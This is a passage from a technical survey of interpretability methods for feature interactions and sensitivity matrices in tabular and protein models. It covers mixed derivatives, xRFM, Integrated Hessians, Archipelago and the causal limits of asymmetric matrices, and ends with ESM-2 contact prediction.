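To compare kinds of measurement, Frohnert and colleagues squared the Jacobian entries for each kind, added them up and took the square root, which avoids the cancellation that occurs in signed averages. The electron density at each site and the interaction between electrons on the same site had the most influence, and the correlation between neighbouring sites had the least. The order was the same for every chain length and across three separately trained networks. Frohnert and colleagues caution that correlations between the inputs limit what can be learned from single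 Jacobian entries.

Although the Jacobian was nearly constant, the reconstruction error was about a hundred times larger when Frohnert and colleagues replaced both the encoder and the network that reverses the compression with linear ones.

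## Reading interactions between pairs of features

To see which features act jointly, analysts use the mean square of the mixed second derivative ∂²f/∂x_j∂x_k, the interaction measure from the first section. Averages of first derivatives can rank features, but they cannot show interactions between them.

Suppose a and b are independent standard normal features, and compare f = ab with g = (a² + b²)/2. The gradient of f is (b, a) and the gradient of g is (a, b). In both models, the two sensitivities are independent and standard normal, so they have the same means, mean absolute values, mean squares, standard deviations and correlation. Yet the mixed derivative of f is 1 at every row, while that of g is 0 because each term in g depends on only one feature. To distinguish the models, an analyst has to know how the sensitivity to a changes when b moves and a stays fixed.

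A mixed derivative has the units of the output per unit of each feature, so comparing pairs fairly requires multiplying it by the standard deviations of both features. For a categorical feature, *Predictive learning via rule ensembles* replaces the derivative with a finite difference. In a model of risk, for example, the interaction between age and smoking for one row is the slope in age when smoking is set to "smoker" minus the slope when it is set to "non-smoker".

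Averaging squared mixed derivatives over rows is safer than evaluating the mixed derivative at one typical point. *TFM-Retouche* (2026), which describes an add-on for tabular foundation models, ranks pairs of accounting ratios by their mixed derivatives at the column means. This can miss an interaction. For f = a²b, the mixed derivative is 2a, which is zero at the column means if a has a mean of zero, although its mean square over standard normal rows is 4.

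The mean square also limits how much variance an interaction can explain. Roustant and colleagues showed that, for independent features, the variance from all interactions involving x_j and x_k is at most

C_j × C_k × E[(∂²f/∂x_j∂x_k)²],

where C_j and C_k are the Poincaré constants of the two features. For f = ab with standard normal features, both sides equal 1. If a and b are instead uniform between 0 and 1, the interaction's variance is 1/144, or 0.0069, and the limit is 1/π⁴, or 0.0103. That is 48% too high, compared with 22% for a single feature, because the slack in the two constants multiplies. Lamboni (2019), in *Integral equalities and inequalities*, warns that such limits can be too high to be useful, especially for interactions. Lamboni's alternative weights each squared derivative by the feature's position in its distribution. Applying it once for each feature gives exactly 1/144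 in the uniform example.

### The gradient outer-product matrix

Some analysts look for joint effects in the first derivatives after all, by multiplying them together. At each row, they multiply the gradient by its own transpose, which gives a square table of products of sensitivities. The repair model of the first section had the gradient (5, 1), so its table has 25 and 1 on the diagonal and 5 in the other two places. The average of these tables over n rows is the gradient outer-product matrix:

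M = (1/n) Σ ∇f(x⁽ⁱ⁾) ∇f(x⁽ⁱ⁾)ᵀ

Its diagonal holds the mean-square sensitivities. Each off-diagonal entry is the average product of two features' sensitivities.

*xRFM* (Beaglehole, Radhakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) builds a tabular model around this matrix. The model is a kernel machine, which weights the training rows by their distance from a new row to predict its value. After a first fit, the training procedure computes M and uses it to stretch and mix the features, so that distance depends mostly on the directions that affect the prediction. It then refits the kernel machine and repeats these steps, typically for no more than ten rounds. For large tables, xRFM first divides the rows into groups of at most 60,000 and trains a separate model on each. It performed best of 32 methods on a benchmark of 100 regression tables, ahead of TabPFN version 2.

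Beaglehole and colleagues read the importance of single features from the diagonal of M and joint effects from its top eigenvectors. The top eigenvector is the direction in which a small step changes the prediction most, measured by the average squared rate of change. They explain that if two features have opposite signs in it, raising one and lowering the other changes the prediction. They also interpret a negative off-diagonal entry as two features having opposite effects on the prediction, and describe other off-diagonal entries as neutral or synergistic.

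Four small models show that it is wrong to treat an off-diagonal entry as an interaction, even though the term "synergistic" suggests doing so. In all four, the features a and b are again independent and standard normal.

| Model | Diagonal entries of M | Off-diagonal entry of M | Mean-square mixed derivative |
|---|---|---|---|
| a + b | 1 and 1 | 1 | 0 |
| a − b | 1 and 1 | −1 | 0 |
| ab | 1 and 1 | 0 | 1 |
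| (a² + b²)/2 | 1 and 1 | 0 | 0 |

The off-diagonal entry of M is largest for a + b, which has no interaction, and zero for ab, which is purely an interaction. A positive entry means that the two sensitivities tend to have the same sign, so raising either feature moves the prediction the same way. For a + b, the top eigenvector of M weights both features equally, and the direction that raises one and lowers the other by the same amount has an eigenvalue of zero. This is useful because it correctly shows that the model depends only on the sum. But the features do not interact, since raising both changes the prediction by exactly the sum of their separate effects.

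The entry also depends on the rows used to compute it. For f = ab, the entry is 6 if a and b are independent with means 2 and 3. If a and b are standard normal but dependent, it equals their correlation. The mixed derivative is 1 regardless of the rows.

Splitting the rows can reveal interactions that are not visible in a single matrix. Beaglehole and colleagues simulated a target that depends on x₁, x₃ and x₅ when x₀ is positive and on x₉, x₁₁ and x₁₃ otherwise, so x₀ interacts with all six. A single matrix for the whole table marks all seven features as relevant without showing which belong together. xRFM splits large tables at the median along the top eigenvector, which here pointed mainly along x₀, and the model on each side identified the right three features. With any differentiable model, an analyst can split the rows by b in the same way and compare the sensitivities to a. If b is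 independent of the other features, a difference larger than the sampling error shows that b interacts with something. If b is correlated with a, the difference may only reflect a curved effect of a.

Some zeros in xRFM's matrices come from the software, which can save time by fixing at zero the entries that link a categorical column to other columns. Beaglehole and colleagues leave comparing the matrix with other explanation methods, such as Shapley values, to future work.

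### Networks without second derivatives

The mixed derivative can miss every interaction in a neural network. Many networks use the ReLU function, max(0, z), which is zero for negative z and z otherwise. A network built from ReLUs and linear layers is piecewise linear, like a surface made of flat panels joined at creases. The gradient is constant within each panel, so every second derivative there is zero. Second derivatives do not exist on the creases, but almost no row of real data lies exactly on one. Automatic differentiation therefore returns zero for every pair of features.

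Even a model as simple as f = ReLU(a + b) contains an interaction between a and b. Raising a from −1 to 1 raises the prediction from 0 to 2 when b is 1, but leaves it at 0 when b is −1.

Janizek, Sturmfels and Lee (*Explaining Explanations*, 2020) solve this by replacing each ReLU in the trained network with the softplus function, log(1 + exp(βz))/β. Softplus rounds off ReLU's corner, and a larger β keeps it closer to ReLU. The network needs no retraining, and they cite a proof that its outputs and first-order attributions change little. In the example, the mixed derivative becomes a ridge along the line a + b = 0, with height β/4 and width proportional to 1/β.

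The mean square of the mixed derivative depends on β. With independent standard normal features, it is about 0.47 in this example for β = 10 and 4.7 for β = 100. It grows because a larger β makes the ridge narrower and higher, and squaring gives more weight to large values. The mean absolute value stays near 0.28, so it is the better summary for a smoothed ReLU network. Anyone who reports a mean square should also give β.

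### Integrated Hessians

Smoothing alone does not help when a network is flat around the rows and steep between them. Janizek and colleagues give the example of a network trained on the exclusive-or function, whose output is high when exactly one of two binary features is 1. The formula a + b − 2ab, used for the coins in the first section, fits the function's four points and has a mixed derivative of −2 everywhere. Their network fits the same points but is flat around each one, so its mixed derivative is zero at every row.

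Their method, Integrated Hessians, adds up the mixed derivatives along a path. It extends integrated gradients, which multiplies each feature's distance from a baseline row x′ by its average first derivative on the straight line from x′ to the explained row x. The resulting score for feature i is itself a function of x, so the same procedure can be applied to that score to find how much feature j contributed to it. For two different features this gives

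Γ_ij(x) = (x_i − x′_i)(x_j − x′_j) ∫₀¹ ∫₀¹ st × ∂²f(x′ + st(x − x′))/∂x_i∂x_j ds dt.

The integrals run over points between the baseline and the row. When i = j, the formula has an extra term with the first derivative, and Γ_ii is the feature's main effect. All the scores add up to f(x) − f(x′). In practice a sum approximates the integrals, and Janizek and colleagues found that about 50 points were enough for most problems and 300 for nearly all. In the exclusive-or network, the path from (0, 0) to (1, 1) crosses the sloping region, so the method detects the negative interaction.

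The method was tested on simulated data with known interactions. In one experiment, five independent features formed ten pairs, and the target was a weighted sum of each pair's product, with coefficients from 10 down to 1 in size. A smooth network was trained on this target, and the estimated interactions were compared with the true ones by rank correlation, where 1 means the same order. A second target used minima and maxima of pairs instead of products.

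| Method | Products, averaged over rows | Products, single rows | Minima and maxima, averaged | Minima and maxima, single rows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated Hessians | 1.000 | 0.991 | 1.000 | 0.313 |
| Plain mixed derivatives | 1.000 | 0.008 | 1.000 | −0.086 |

Plain mixed derivatives did just as well as the path method at ranking pairs over the whole table. They failed on single rows partly because the true contribution of a pair at one row is c × x_i × x_j, which changes sign with the features, while the mixed derivative is c at every row. An analyst who wants one ranking for a table therefore has little reason to use the path method, unless the model is flat at most rows.

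In another simulation, Janizek and colleagues built a target from 20 interactions among ten features. They took the interactions that each method ranked highest, replaced them with noise, and retrained the network to see how fast its error grew. Integrated Hessians did as well as an approximate Shapley interaction index, which extends Shapley values to pairs, and better than the other methods. The researchers also trained a network on 12,362 measurements of how leukaemia cells respond to pairs of drugs. The network had learned a strong negative interaction between venetoclax and artemisinin, which external data confirmed. They caution that such interactions describe the model, which may have learned confounded relationships.

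The scores don't separate interactions cleanly from main effects. For f = ab with a baseline of zero, the integral of st is 1/4, so Γ_ab and Γ_ba are each ab/4. The other half of the prediction goes to the two main effects, although neither feature affects the prediction when the other is zero. *Distributing Synergy Functions* (2023) criticises this and proposes a correction that first assigns each pure main effect or pairwise interaction to the feature or pair involved, then uses Integrated Hessians only for terms that involve three or more features.

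*Higher-Order Feature Attribution* (Butler, Feng and Djurić, 2025) applies integrated gradients three or more times to score interactions among three or more features. Pairwise scores can't distinguish the product x₁x₂x₃ from three separate pairs, because both give each pair a non-zero score. A third application gives the trio a non-zero score only if the three features interact together. The paper fitted a smooth model to 500 noisy rows generated by 3x₁x₂x₃ + x₄ + x₅ + x₅x₆ + x₆x₇x₈ and recovered the pairs and the trios.

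### Interaction depends on the output scale

Two features can interact on one scale of the output and not on another. Suppose a classifier's log odds are a + b, so its probability is p = 1/(1 + exp(−a − b)). The log odds are additive. The derivative of the probability with respect to a is p(1 − p), and differentiating this with respect to b gives

∂²p/∂a∂b = p(1 − p)(1 − 2p).

At p = 0.9 this is 0.9 × 0.1 × (−0.8) = −0.072. It is zero at p = 0.5 and +0.072 at p = 0.1.

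Realistic changes in two features can produce a large apparent interaction in the predicted probability, even when the model only adds their effects in log odds. Suppose two risk factors each add 1 to the log odds for every patient. A patient who starts at log odds of −4 has a risk of 1.8%, which rises to 4.7% with one factor and 11.9% with both. The first factor adds 2.9 percentage points and the second adds 7.2, so the two appear to reinforce each other. For a patient who starts at log odds of 2, the risk rises from 88.1% to 95.3% with one factor and 98.2% with both, so the same factors appear to weaken each other.

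For any smooth change of scale g, the chain rule gives

∂²g(f)/∂a∂b = g′(f) × ∂²f/∂a∂b + g″(f) × (∂f/∂a) × (∂f/∂b).

The second term is the interaction that the new scale introduces. It contains the product of the two sensitivities, which is the row's contribution to the off-diagonal entry of M. So a large off-diagonal entry can indicate that a pair would start to interact if the output were on a curved scale. For example, when a model predicts the logarithm of a price and an analyst converts the predictions to dollars, effects that were added together become multiplied.

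Some interactions exist on every output scale. If raising a increases the prediction at one value of b and decreases it at another, with the other features fixed, no increasing function of the output can make the model additive. This is because an increasing function preserves the direction of each effect, and in an additive model the direction of a's effect cannot depend on b. Such a reversal is stronger evidence that two features work together than a non-zero mixed derivative.

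Otherwise, the best scale depends on the question. Probabilities suit a hospital that wants to know how many extra cases two risk factors cause together, and log odds suit an analyst who wants to describe the model's formula. In a model with several classes, the raw logit of one class is a poor choice, for the reason Srinivas and Fleuret gave. Adding the product ab to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged but gives every logit a new interaction between a and b.

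### Four predictions instead of a derivative

Interactions can also be measured without derivatives. If the features take the values a and b in the explained row and a′ and b′ in a baseline row, the four-corner difference is

f(a, b) − f(a′, b) − f(a, b′) + f(a′, b′).

A four-corner difference compares the effect of changing the first feature at two values of the second, and it is zero if the two features don't interact. Dividing this difference by the product of the two step lengths gives the average mixed derivative over the rectangle between the corners. For ReLU(a + b), with a and b each set to 1 and −1, the difference is 2, even though the mixed derivative is zero at two of the corners and does not exist at the other two, which lie on the crease a + b = 0. The method also works on tree ensembles and on categorical columns, where the step is a switch from one category to another.

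Tsang, Rambhatla and Liu (2020), in *How does this interaction affect me?*, use these differences in a method called Archipelago. The difference for one pair can depend on the values of all the other features. If each of the other d−2 features takes either its row value or its baseline value, there are 2^(d−2) combinations. Archipelago computes the difference for only two of them, one with all the other features at their row values and one with all of them at their baseline values, then averages the squares. In a model that predicts clicks on advertisements, it found an interaction between two categorical columns, the user's device and the banner's position, but there was no known answer to compare this with.

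Tsang and colleagues tested Archipelago on four synthetic functions of 40 features. On sums of products, Archipelago, Integrated Hessians and two Shapley-based indices all ranked every interacting pair above every non-interacting pair. The other three functions contained conditions that require up to 20 features to have particular values. Archipelago again ranked the pairs perfectly, while the competing methods that could be run did little better than chance. But these functions suited the two combinations that Archipelago checks. If 18 other features are set at random, the condition needed to see a pair's effect holds on average once in 262,144 tries.

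Archipelago can miss an interaction that appears only when some of the other features have their row values and the rest have their baseline values. Tsang and colleagues consider this unlikely because their baselines represent the absence of a signal, such as a blank in place of a word. The argument is weaker for tables, where a baseline such as average blood pressure is an ordinary value that could interact with a high glucose reading.

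A single baseline is also hard to choose for a table. Oh (2026), in *How do features act in an individual prediction?*, instead uses many rows drawn from the training data and averages the four-corner difference over them. Oh explains the predicted probability of a class, while Tsang and colleagues explain its logit, so the two methods can disagree about the same classifier even with the same rows.

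Oh also points out that an interaction score does not show how two features work together. Suppose two binary features are each equally likely to be 0 or 1 in the background rows. If a model outputs 1 when either feature is 1, the score at (1, 1), averaged over the background rows, is 1 − 1 − 1 + 0.75 = −0.25. If a model outputs 1 only when both are 1, the score at (1, 0) is 0 − 0 − 0.5 + 0.25 = −0.25. In the first case each feature makes the other unnecessary, and in the second the absent feature blocks the present one. To tell the cases apart, readers need to look at the separate predictions as well as the score that combines them.

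The number of passes through the model for a single row differs greatly between methods:

| Method | Passes with d features | Passes with 100 features |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient outer product (does not measure interactions) | 1 | 1 |
| Mixed derivatives | d | 100 |
| Integrated Hessians with 50 points | 50d | 5,000 |
| Archipelago | d² + d + 2 | 10,102 |
| Four-corner differences with 100 background rows | 50d² + 50d + 1 | 505,001 |

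The first three methods use backward passes, each of which takes as long as a few predictions, so their advantage is somewhat smaller than it looks. Oh reduces the work by first measuring how strongly each feature interacts with all the others combined, then testing pairs only among the top 12. With 100 features and 100 background rows, this takes about 26,700 predictions.

The mean-square mixed derivative is the natural first choice for a smooth model with many numeric columns. Four-corner differences are better for tree ensembles, ReLU networks and tables with many categories. They are also useful for checking the pairs that the derivatives rank highest.

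### Interactions that arise by chance

A flexible model fitted to a finite table will contain some interaction between almost every pair of features, even if the target has none. In Oh's tests, the method recovered the interactions exactly when it was applied to the true simulated functions. When it was applied instead to models fitted to data from those functions, 86% to 91% of the pairs it ranked highest for a row were real interactions, compared with 91% to 95% for specialised interaction indices.

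*Predictive learning via rule ensembles* checks whether an interaction score is larger than chance would produce by comparing it with scores from data without interactions. The analyst fits an additive model to the table, shuffles its errors among the rows, and adds them back to the model's predictions. This gives a new target that has no interactions but is about as noisy as the original. The analyst then trains the full model on this target in the usual way, computes the interaction scores, and repeats the process several times. A pair is worth examining if its original score is well above these reference scores.

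A test of the method used 5,000 simulated rows with 100 features, only eight of which affected the target. Three of the eight acted together, two others acted as a pair, and the remaining three had separate effects. The interaction scores measured how much of the model's average response to a group of features remained after subtracting the responses to smaller groups. Compared with ten reference runs, the scores correctly identified the group of three and the pair, and showed no evidence of interaction for the other three features. The same reference runs would work for mean-square mixed derivatives, but the model would have to be retrained for each run.

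## Feature-to-feature sensitivity matrices and their asymmetry

Some models predict every column of a table instead of a single target. An imputer fills in missing values, and a masked model learns by predicting hidden cells from the visible ones. *FEAT* (Song, Qian and colleagues, 2026) describes a masked tabular foundation model that replaces each hidden value with a learned marker and has a separate output layer for estimating that value.

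The derivatives of such a model show which columns it uses to predict which others. Write x̂_i for the model's prediction of column i from the other columns. The feature-to-feature sensitivity matrix has the entries

S_ij = average over rows of ∂x̂_i/∂x_j.

Entry (i, j) of the matrix is the signed mean of the sensitivity of the model's prediction for column i to input column j. The diagonal is empty because the analyst hides column i while the model predicts it. A model that could see column i would copy it, and its prediction's sensitivities to all the other columns would be zero. A table with 100 columns takes 100 forward and 100 backward passes for each table row, one of each per hidden column.

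The matrix is usually asymmetric because S_ij and S_ji are first derivatives of two different functions, one that predicts column i and one that predicts column j. A Hessian holds the second derivatives of a single function, and it is symmetric when that function is smooth because the order of differentiation doesn't matter.

Units account for part of the difference. Suppose height and weight have standard deviations of 10 cm and 15 kg, and their correlation is 0.5. The best linear prediction of weight rises by 0.75 kg per centimetre, and the best linear prediction of height rises by 0.33 cm per kilogram. Measured in standard deviations, both slopes are 0.5. Standardising therefore makes the matrix symmetric when there are two columns and the predictions are linear, but usually not when there are three or more columns.

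### The Gaussian case

For Gaussian data the entries have an exact formula. Suppose the columns have mean zero and a joint normal distribution. The precision matrix Ω is the inverse of their covariance matrix, and the logarithm of the density is

log p(x) = constant − ½ xᵀΩx.

If every column except x_i is fixed, this is a parabola in x_i with second derivative −Ω_ii. A parabola of this shape is the log density of a normal distribution with variance 1/Ω_ii. This is the conditional variance of column i, the error variance that remains when the best possible model predicts the column from all the others. The best prediction is at the top of the parabola, where the derivative is zero:

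Ω_ii x_i + Σ_{j≠i} Ω_ij x_j = 0.

Solving for x_i gives x̂_i = −Σ_{j≠i} (Ω_ij/Ω_ii) x_j, so

S_ij = −Ω_ij/Ω_ii.

*Partial Correlation Estimation by Joint Sparse Regression Models* (Peng, Wang and colleagues, 2008) gives the same formula for the coefficients of the best linear prediction, without requiring the data to be normally distributed. When the data are not normal, a nonlinear model's sensitivities can differ from these coefficients.

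Since Ω is symmetric, the two entries for a pair have the same numerator and differ only in the diagonal element that divides it. Their ratio and product are

S_ij/S_ji = Ω_jj/Ω_ii = (conditional variance of i)/(conditional variance of j),

S_ij × S_ji = Ω_ij²/(Ω_ii Ω_jj) = ρ_ij².

Here ρ_ij is the partial correlation, which is the correlation between the residuals of columns i and j after linearly regressing each on the remaining columns. For standardised columns, a column's conditional variance is 1 − R², where R² is the share of its variance that the other columns explain. The larger entry of a pair is therefore the one for predicting the less predictable column.

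This also provides a check on a fitted model. Dividing each row i of S by the conditional variance of column i gives a matrix with entries −Ω_ij, which is symmetric because its entries are mixed second derivatives of log p. An analyst can estimate the conditional variance with the model's mean squared error for that column on new rows. If the rescaled matrix is still clearly asymmetric, the relationships are curved, the estimates are noisy, or the model's predictions for different columns are inconsistent with each other.

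### Three columns and their possible causes

Suppose three standardised columns A, B and C have correlations of 0.8 between A and B, 0.8 between B and C, and 0.64 between A and C. Inverting the correlation matrix gives diagonal elements of 2.78 for A and C and 4.56 for B. The off-diagonal element is −2.22 for A and B, −2.22 for B and C, and zero for A and C. The sensitivities are:

| Predicted column | Sensitivity to A | Sensitivity to B | Sensitivity to C |
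|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 0.80 | 0 |
| B | 0.49 | – | 0.49 |
| C | 0 | 0.80 | – |

The conditional variance is 0.36 for A and 0.22 for B. Their ratio, 1.64, equals the ratio of the two entries, 0.80 to 0.49. The geometric mean of the entries, √(0.80 × 0.49) = 0.62, is the partial correlation of A and B.

A and C are strongly dependent, but the sensitivities between them are zero because C adds no information beyond what B already provides. If the analyst hides B as well, the sensitivity of A to C becomes 0.64. Analysts using a masked model therefore need to report which columns were visible.

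At least three causal structures fit these numbers. In the chain A → B → C, B equals 0.8A plus independent noise, and C equals 0.8B plus independent noise. The reversed chain C → B → A has the same coefficients. In the third structure, B is a common cause, and A and C each equal 0.8B plus independent noise. If each noise term has variance 0.36, all three structures give the same correlations, and so the same precision matrix and the same sensitivities.

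The larger entry of each pair does not reliably indicate the direction of influence between the two columns. In the example, reading it as an influence of the input on the predicted column gives B → A and B → C, which is right for the common cause and wrong for both chains. The entries in B's row are smaller only because B has two neighbours that help to predict it.

More data would not help. *Distinguishing cause from effect using observational data* (2014) shows that, for two variables, every linear Gaussian model in which X causes Y has a counterpart in which Y causes X, with the same joint distribution. *Characterizing Distribution Equivalence and Structure Learning for Cyclic and Acyclic Directed Graphs* (2019) proves that, for linear Gaussian models without cycles, two causal graphs can produce the same distributions exactly when they imply the same conditional independences. The two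 chains and the common cause all imply only one conditional independence, that of A and C given B.

A structure in which A and C both cause B can be distinguished from these three, because A and C are independent when B is unknown. This structure also shows that two features can have a large sensitivity without being correlated. If A and C are independent and B = 0.6A + 0.6C plus noise of variance 0.28, the sensitivity of A to C is −0.56. For a given value of B, a higher C accounts for more of B, so the expected value of A is lower.

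*Causal discovery of linear acyclic models with arbitrary distributions* (2012) shows that if the noise in a variable is non-Gaussian, the data can identify the direction of every causal link attached to that variable. The evidence is in the shape of the distribution, which the sensitivities of the best linear predictions miss because they depend only on the covariances.

Simulations can make the asymmetry look more informative than it is. *A Scale-Invariant Sorting Criterion to Find a Causal Order* (2023) reports that in many common simulation schemes, columns further down the causal order tend to have a higher R². Variance accumulates from cause to effect, but the simulator draws each column's own noise without regard to its position, so that noise tends to make up a smaller share of the variance in later columns. Sorting by R² can then recover the causal order, even after standardising.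 The asymmetry of S would appear to work on such data too, since for standardised columns it depends on the same R² values. But in the chain above, R² is 0.64 for A and C and 0.78 for B, so sorting by R² puts the middle column last.

### Drivers and outcomes in StructuralCFN

Li (2026), in *Structural Compositional Function Networks*, interprets an asymmetric matrix causally. Li's model, StructuralCFN, computes a "context" for each feature from all the other features, using polynomials and sine waves of weighted sums. It then predicts the target from the features and their contexts. Li builds the matrix from the sizes of the learned weights. Entry (i, j) is the share of feature j in the context of feature i, and each row sums to 1. According to Li, the asymmetry lets researchers distinguish "System Drivers" from "Dependent Outcomes". In data on diabetes patients, Li identifies LDL cholesterol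 as a main driver of triglycerides and glucose and notes that this agrees with clinical models of metabolism.

The matrix contains weights rather than derivatives, but the same objection applies. If we scale the sensitivities in the three-column example so that each row adds up to 1, the entry for predicting A from B becomes 1 and the entry for predicting B from A becomes 0.5. B then looks like the driver of both A and C, even when the true structure is the chain in which A drives everything. Dividing by row totals itself also creates asymmetry, since the two entries of a pair have different divisors.

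StructuralCFN's contexts are even harder to interpret than an imputer's predictions. According to Li's description of the training, a feature's context has to help predict the target but doesn't have to match the feature. A large entry might therefore reflect an interaction that affects the target rather than a dependence between the two columns.

Li tested the matrix on simulated data where the target was x₀² + sin(3x₁x₂) plus noise, with x₀, x₁ and x₂ drawn independently. The features x₁ and x₂ interact in the target, but neither predicts or causes the other. Li reports that in a larger version, with 20 features and five interacting pairs, the model found all the pairs in each of 20 trials, with no false positives among the noise features. This is good evidence that the matrix can detect interacting pairs, but not that it can tell drivers from outcomes, because no feature in the simulation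 caused another. Li also reports that the main pattern in the matrix was the same in 95% of runs from 20 random starting points, but a wrong direction could be just as repeatable.

### Making the matrix symmetric

An analyst who only wants to know which columns are directly related can combine the two entries of each pair. In the linear case, their geometric mean, with the sign they share, is the partial correlation, which doesn't depend on units. For height and weight it is √(0.75 × 0.33) = 0.5, whether height is in centimetres or metres. The ordinary average is 0.54 in centimetres and 37.5 in metres, so it only makes sense for standardised columns. In the three-column example, the ordinary average is 0.64, close to the geometric mean of 0.62.

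The geometric mean fails if the two entries have opposite signs. This cannot happen with the best linear predictions, but it can with fitted models. Peng and colleagues warn of it when a separate lasso predicts each column. The lassos may also make one entry zero and the other non-zero. Erickson and Rydén (2025), in *Non-asymptotic Estimation of Sparse Partial Correlation via Joint Partial Regression*, list the usual remedies: linking two columns only if both entries are non-zero, linking them if either is, averaging the entries, or replacing the whole matrix with the nearest valid one, which can turn zeros into non-zero entries.

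It is better to prevent the disagreement during fitting. Peng and colleagues fit all the regressions together with a single partial correlation for each pair, which guarantees that the signs agree. Erickson and Rydén also fit the regressions together, after estimating each column's error variance, and require the result to be a valid precision matrix.

Neural masked models have no such constraint. *Inconsistencies in Masked Language Models* (2023) explains that they can express more conditional distributions than a single joint distribution can determine. For two binary columns, three numbers fix the joint distribution, since the four probabilities add up to 1. A masked model has four free numbers, the probability of each column being 1 for each value of the other, and most choices of these don't correspond to any joint distribution. Strong correlation between columns makes this problem worse,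 because very different sensitivities can then give almost equally good predictions.

For categorical columns, a consistent model gives symmetric results if the analyst measures changes in log odds. Suppose column i changes from a to a′, and we record how much this changes the log odds of b′ against b in column j. With the other columns fixed, the result is

log P(a′, b′) − log P(a′, b) − log P(a, b′) + log P(a, b),

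where P is the joint probability of the whole row. This is the four-corner difference of the previous section, applied to log P. It is the same whichever of the two columns the model predicts, so averaging the two directions removes only the model's inconsistencies. The best-tested sensitivity matrices, which come from biology, use this scale.

### Contacts in proteins

A protein is a chain of amino acids, of 20 standard types, that folds into a three-dimensional shape. Two positions that are far apart in the chain can touch in the folded protein. A mutation at one often requires a compensating mutation at the other, so the positions become statistically dependent across related proteins. Biologists can line up these proteins in a table called an alignment, with one protein per row and one position per column. Laboratory measurements of the folded shape show which positions touch, providing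 a ground truth that ordinary tables seldom have.

In *Protein language models learn evolutionary statistics of interacting sequence motifs* (2024), Zhang, Wayment-Steele and colleagues studied ESM-2, a model trained to predict masked amino acids from the rest of the chain. They replaced the amino acid at each position with each of the 20 types in turn and recorded how all the model's logits changed. For a protein of length L this gives L × 20 × L × 20 numbers, which they call the categorical Jacobian.

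They then reduced these numbers to one score per pair of positions. They first centred the numbers on their means, which removes, among other things, any irrelevant shift common to all 20 logits at a position. Next they symmetrised the result and, for each pair, took the square root of the sum of squares over the 20 × 20 amino acid combinations. Finally, they subtracted from each score the product of its row and column totals divided by the grand total, to correct for positions that score highly with every other position.

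The test covered 1,431 proteins. For each one, Zhang and colleagues took the L/2 highest-scoring pairs among positions more than 24 places apart and counted how many were real contacts.

| Method | Share of predicted contacts that were real |
|---|---|
| Linear model fitted to an alignment | 0.67 |
| Categorical Jacobian of ESM-2 | 0.80 |
| Supervised output layer on ESM-2 | 0.87 |

The linear model uses the inverse of a covariance matrix, as in the Gaussian case above, with a 0/1 column for each amino acid at each position. It learned only from relatives of one protein, whereas ESM-2 learned from a large collection of proteins, so the difference between 0.67 and 0.80 reflects the models as well as the methods used to extract contacts from them. The supervised layer did best, but earlier researchers had trained it on known contacts. Zhang and colleagues obtained 0.80 without training on any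 contacts.

Replacing one amino acid at a time is also much faster than computing every four-corner difference from double mutations. A protein of 256 positions has about 12 million double mutations, but only 5,120 single replacements. Zhang and colleagues found the single replacements sufficient.

Ordinary derivatives worked worse. ESM-2 receives each amino acid as a list of zeros with a single 1, and an analyst can change these numbers slightly. In a linear model, every step size gives the same slope. In ESM-2, a small step did not change the output properly, which suggests saturation. The predicted contacts became more accurate as the step grew, and replacing the whole amino acid gave the best results. Zhang and colleagues confirmed this advantage on 383 proteins. The result also supports switching whole categories in ordinary tables.

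This evidence is only about which positions are related. It doesn't address direction, because a contact has no direction and symmetrising the matrix removes any that it might have contained.

### Renaming the amino acids

Because the predicted contacts are accurate, many researchers have concluded that protein models have learned which positions evolve together. Batra and Keluskar (2026) tested this in *Protein Language Models Fail To Capture Contact Predictions Under Invariant Relabeling* by renaming the amino acids in the same way throughout all the sequences, for example replacing every A with a W and every W with a K. This changes the letters but not the statistical relationships between positions, so a method that relies only on those relationships should predict the same contacts.

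Batra and Keluskar proved that two standard statistical methods have this property. One of them, the inverse-covariance method, predicted exactly the same contacts in all 136 runs on renamed alignments. They then computed the categorical Jacobian of the 650-million-parameter ESM-2 for nine proteins. When they randomly renamed all 20 amino acids, the model still predicted only 1.5% of its original contacts, about what chance would give. For one protein, ubiquitin, the share of predicted contacts that were real fell from 0.737 to 0.053. Across five sizes of ESM-2, from 8 million to 3 billion parameters, larger models did no better.

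The result depended heavily on which amino acids were exchanged. When Batra and Keluskar exchanged only chemically similar ones, 65.5% of the contacts remained. For the protein cytochrome c, this exchange changed 76 of 104 positions and kept 69.9% of the contacts, while random substitutions at the same 76 positions kept 1.3%. So the number of changed positions does not explain the loss of contacts. The benefit of exchanging similar amino acids varied between proteins, however, and protein G still lost almost all its contacts.

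Any model might fail on sequences unlike its training data, and this unfamiliarity seems to explain some, but not all, of the contacts ESM-2 loses on renamed proteins. Batra and Keluskar measured how improbable the renamed sequences were under the model. Improbability was correlated with lost contacts, but it stopped rising once six amino acids had been renamed, while the remaining contacts fell from 35.4% at that point to 1.5% with all 20 renamed.

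Results from ESM-2 are also harder to interpret because its input is a single protein with no alignment. Any statistics it uses about related proteins must have been stored during training, under the original letters, so renaming the letters would make them unusable even if they were correct. The test therefore rules out a model that works out contacts from relationships between positions regardless of the letters, but not one that relies on stored statistics about how particular amino acids vary together. The latter is closer to the proposal by Zhang and colleagues that ESM-2 has learned which short stretches of sequence tend to be in contact. When they hid most of a protein, revealing the neighbours of two touching stretches restored the predicted contacts about three times as effectively as revealing the same number of positions at random.

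The results for another model, MSA Transformer, are more informative because it takes the alignment as input. The renamed alignment still contained all the statistical relationships, but only 14.7% of the model's contacts remained. Batra and Keluskar did not retrain any of the neural models on renamed proteins, and they note that a retrained model might pass the test.

In either case, a sensitivity matrix can agree well with the ground truth without showing how the model arrived at it. The same problem could occur with tabular data if a model relied on familiar category names or column formats. Agreement on ordinary rows would not reveal this reliance, but consistently recoding the categories might.

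### Contacts from attention weights

The same contacts can be read from ESM-2's attention weights without changing the input. The model has hundreds of attention heads, each of which calculates how much every position draws on every other. Thorstenson (2026), in *Protein contacts are already in the attention*, ranked the heads by how well their weights matched the known contacts in ten proteins, then averaged the weights of the best few, usually ten. Reading a protein's contacts this way takes one forward pass, compared with about 19 per position for the categorical Jacobian.

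Thorstenson compared the two methods on 29 proteins that were published after ESM-2's training data was collected and were not closely related to known proteins. With the 650-million-parameter version, 45.9% of the contacts predicted from the averaged heads were real, compared with 36.9% for the categorical Jacobian. The best single head scored 39.6%, not significantly different from the Jacobian's score.

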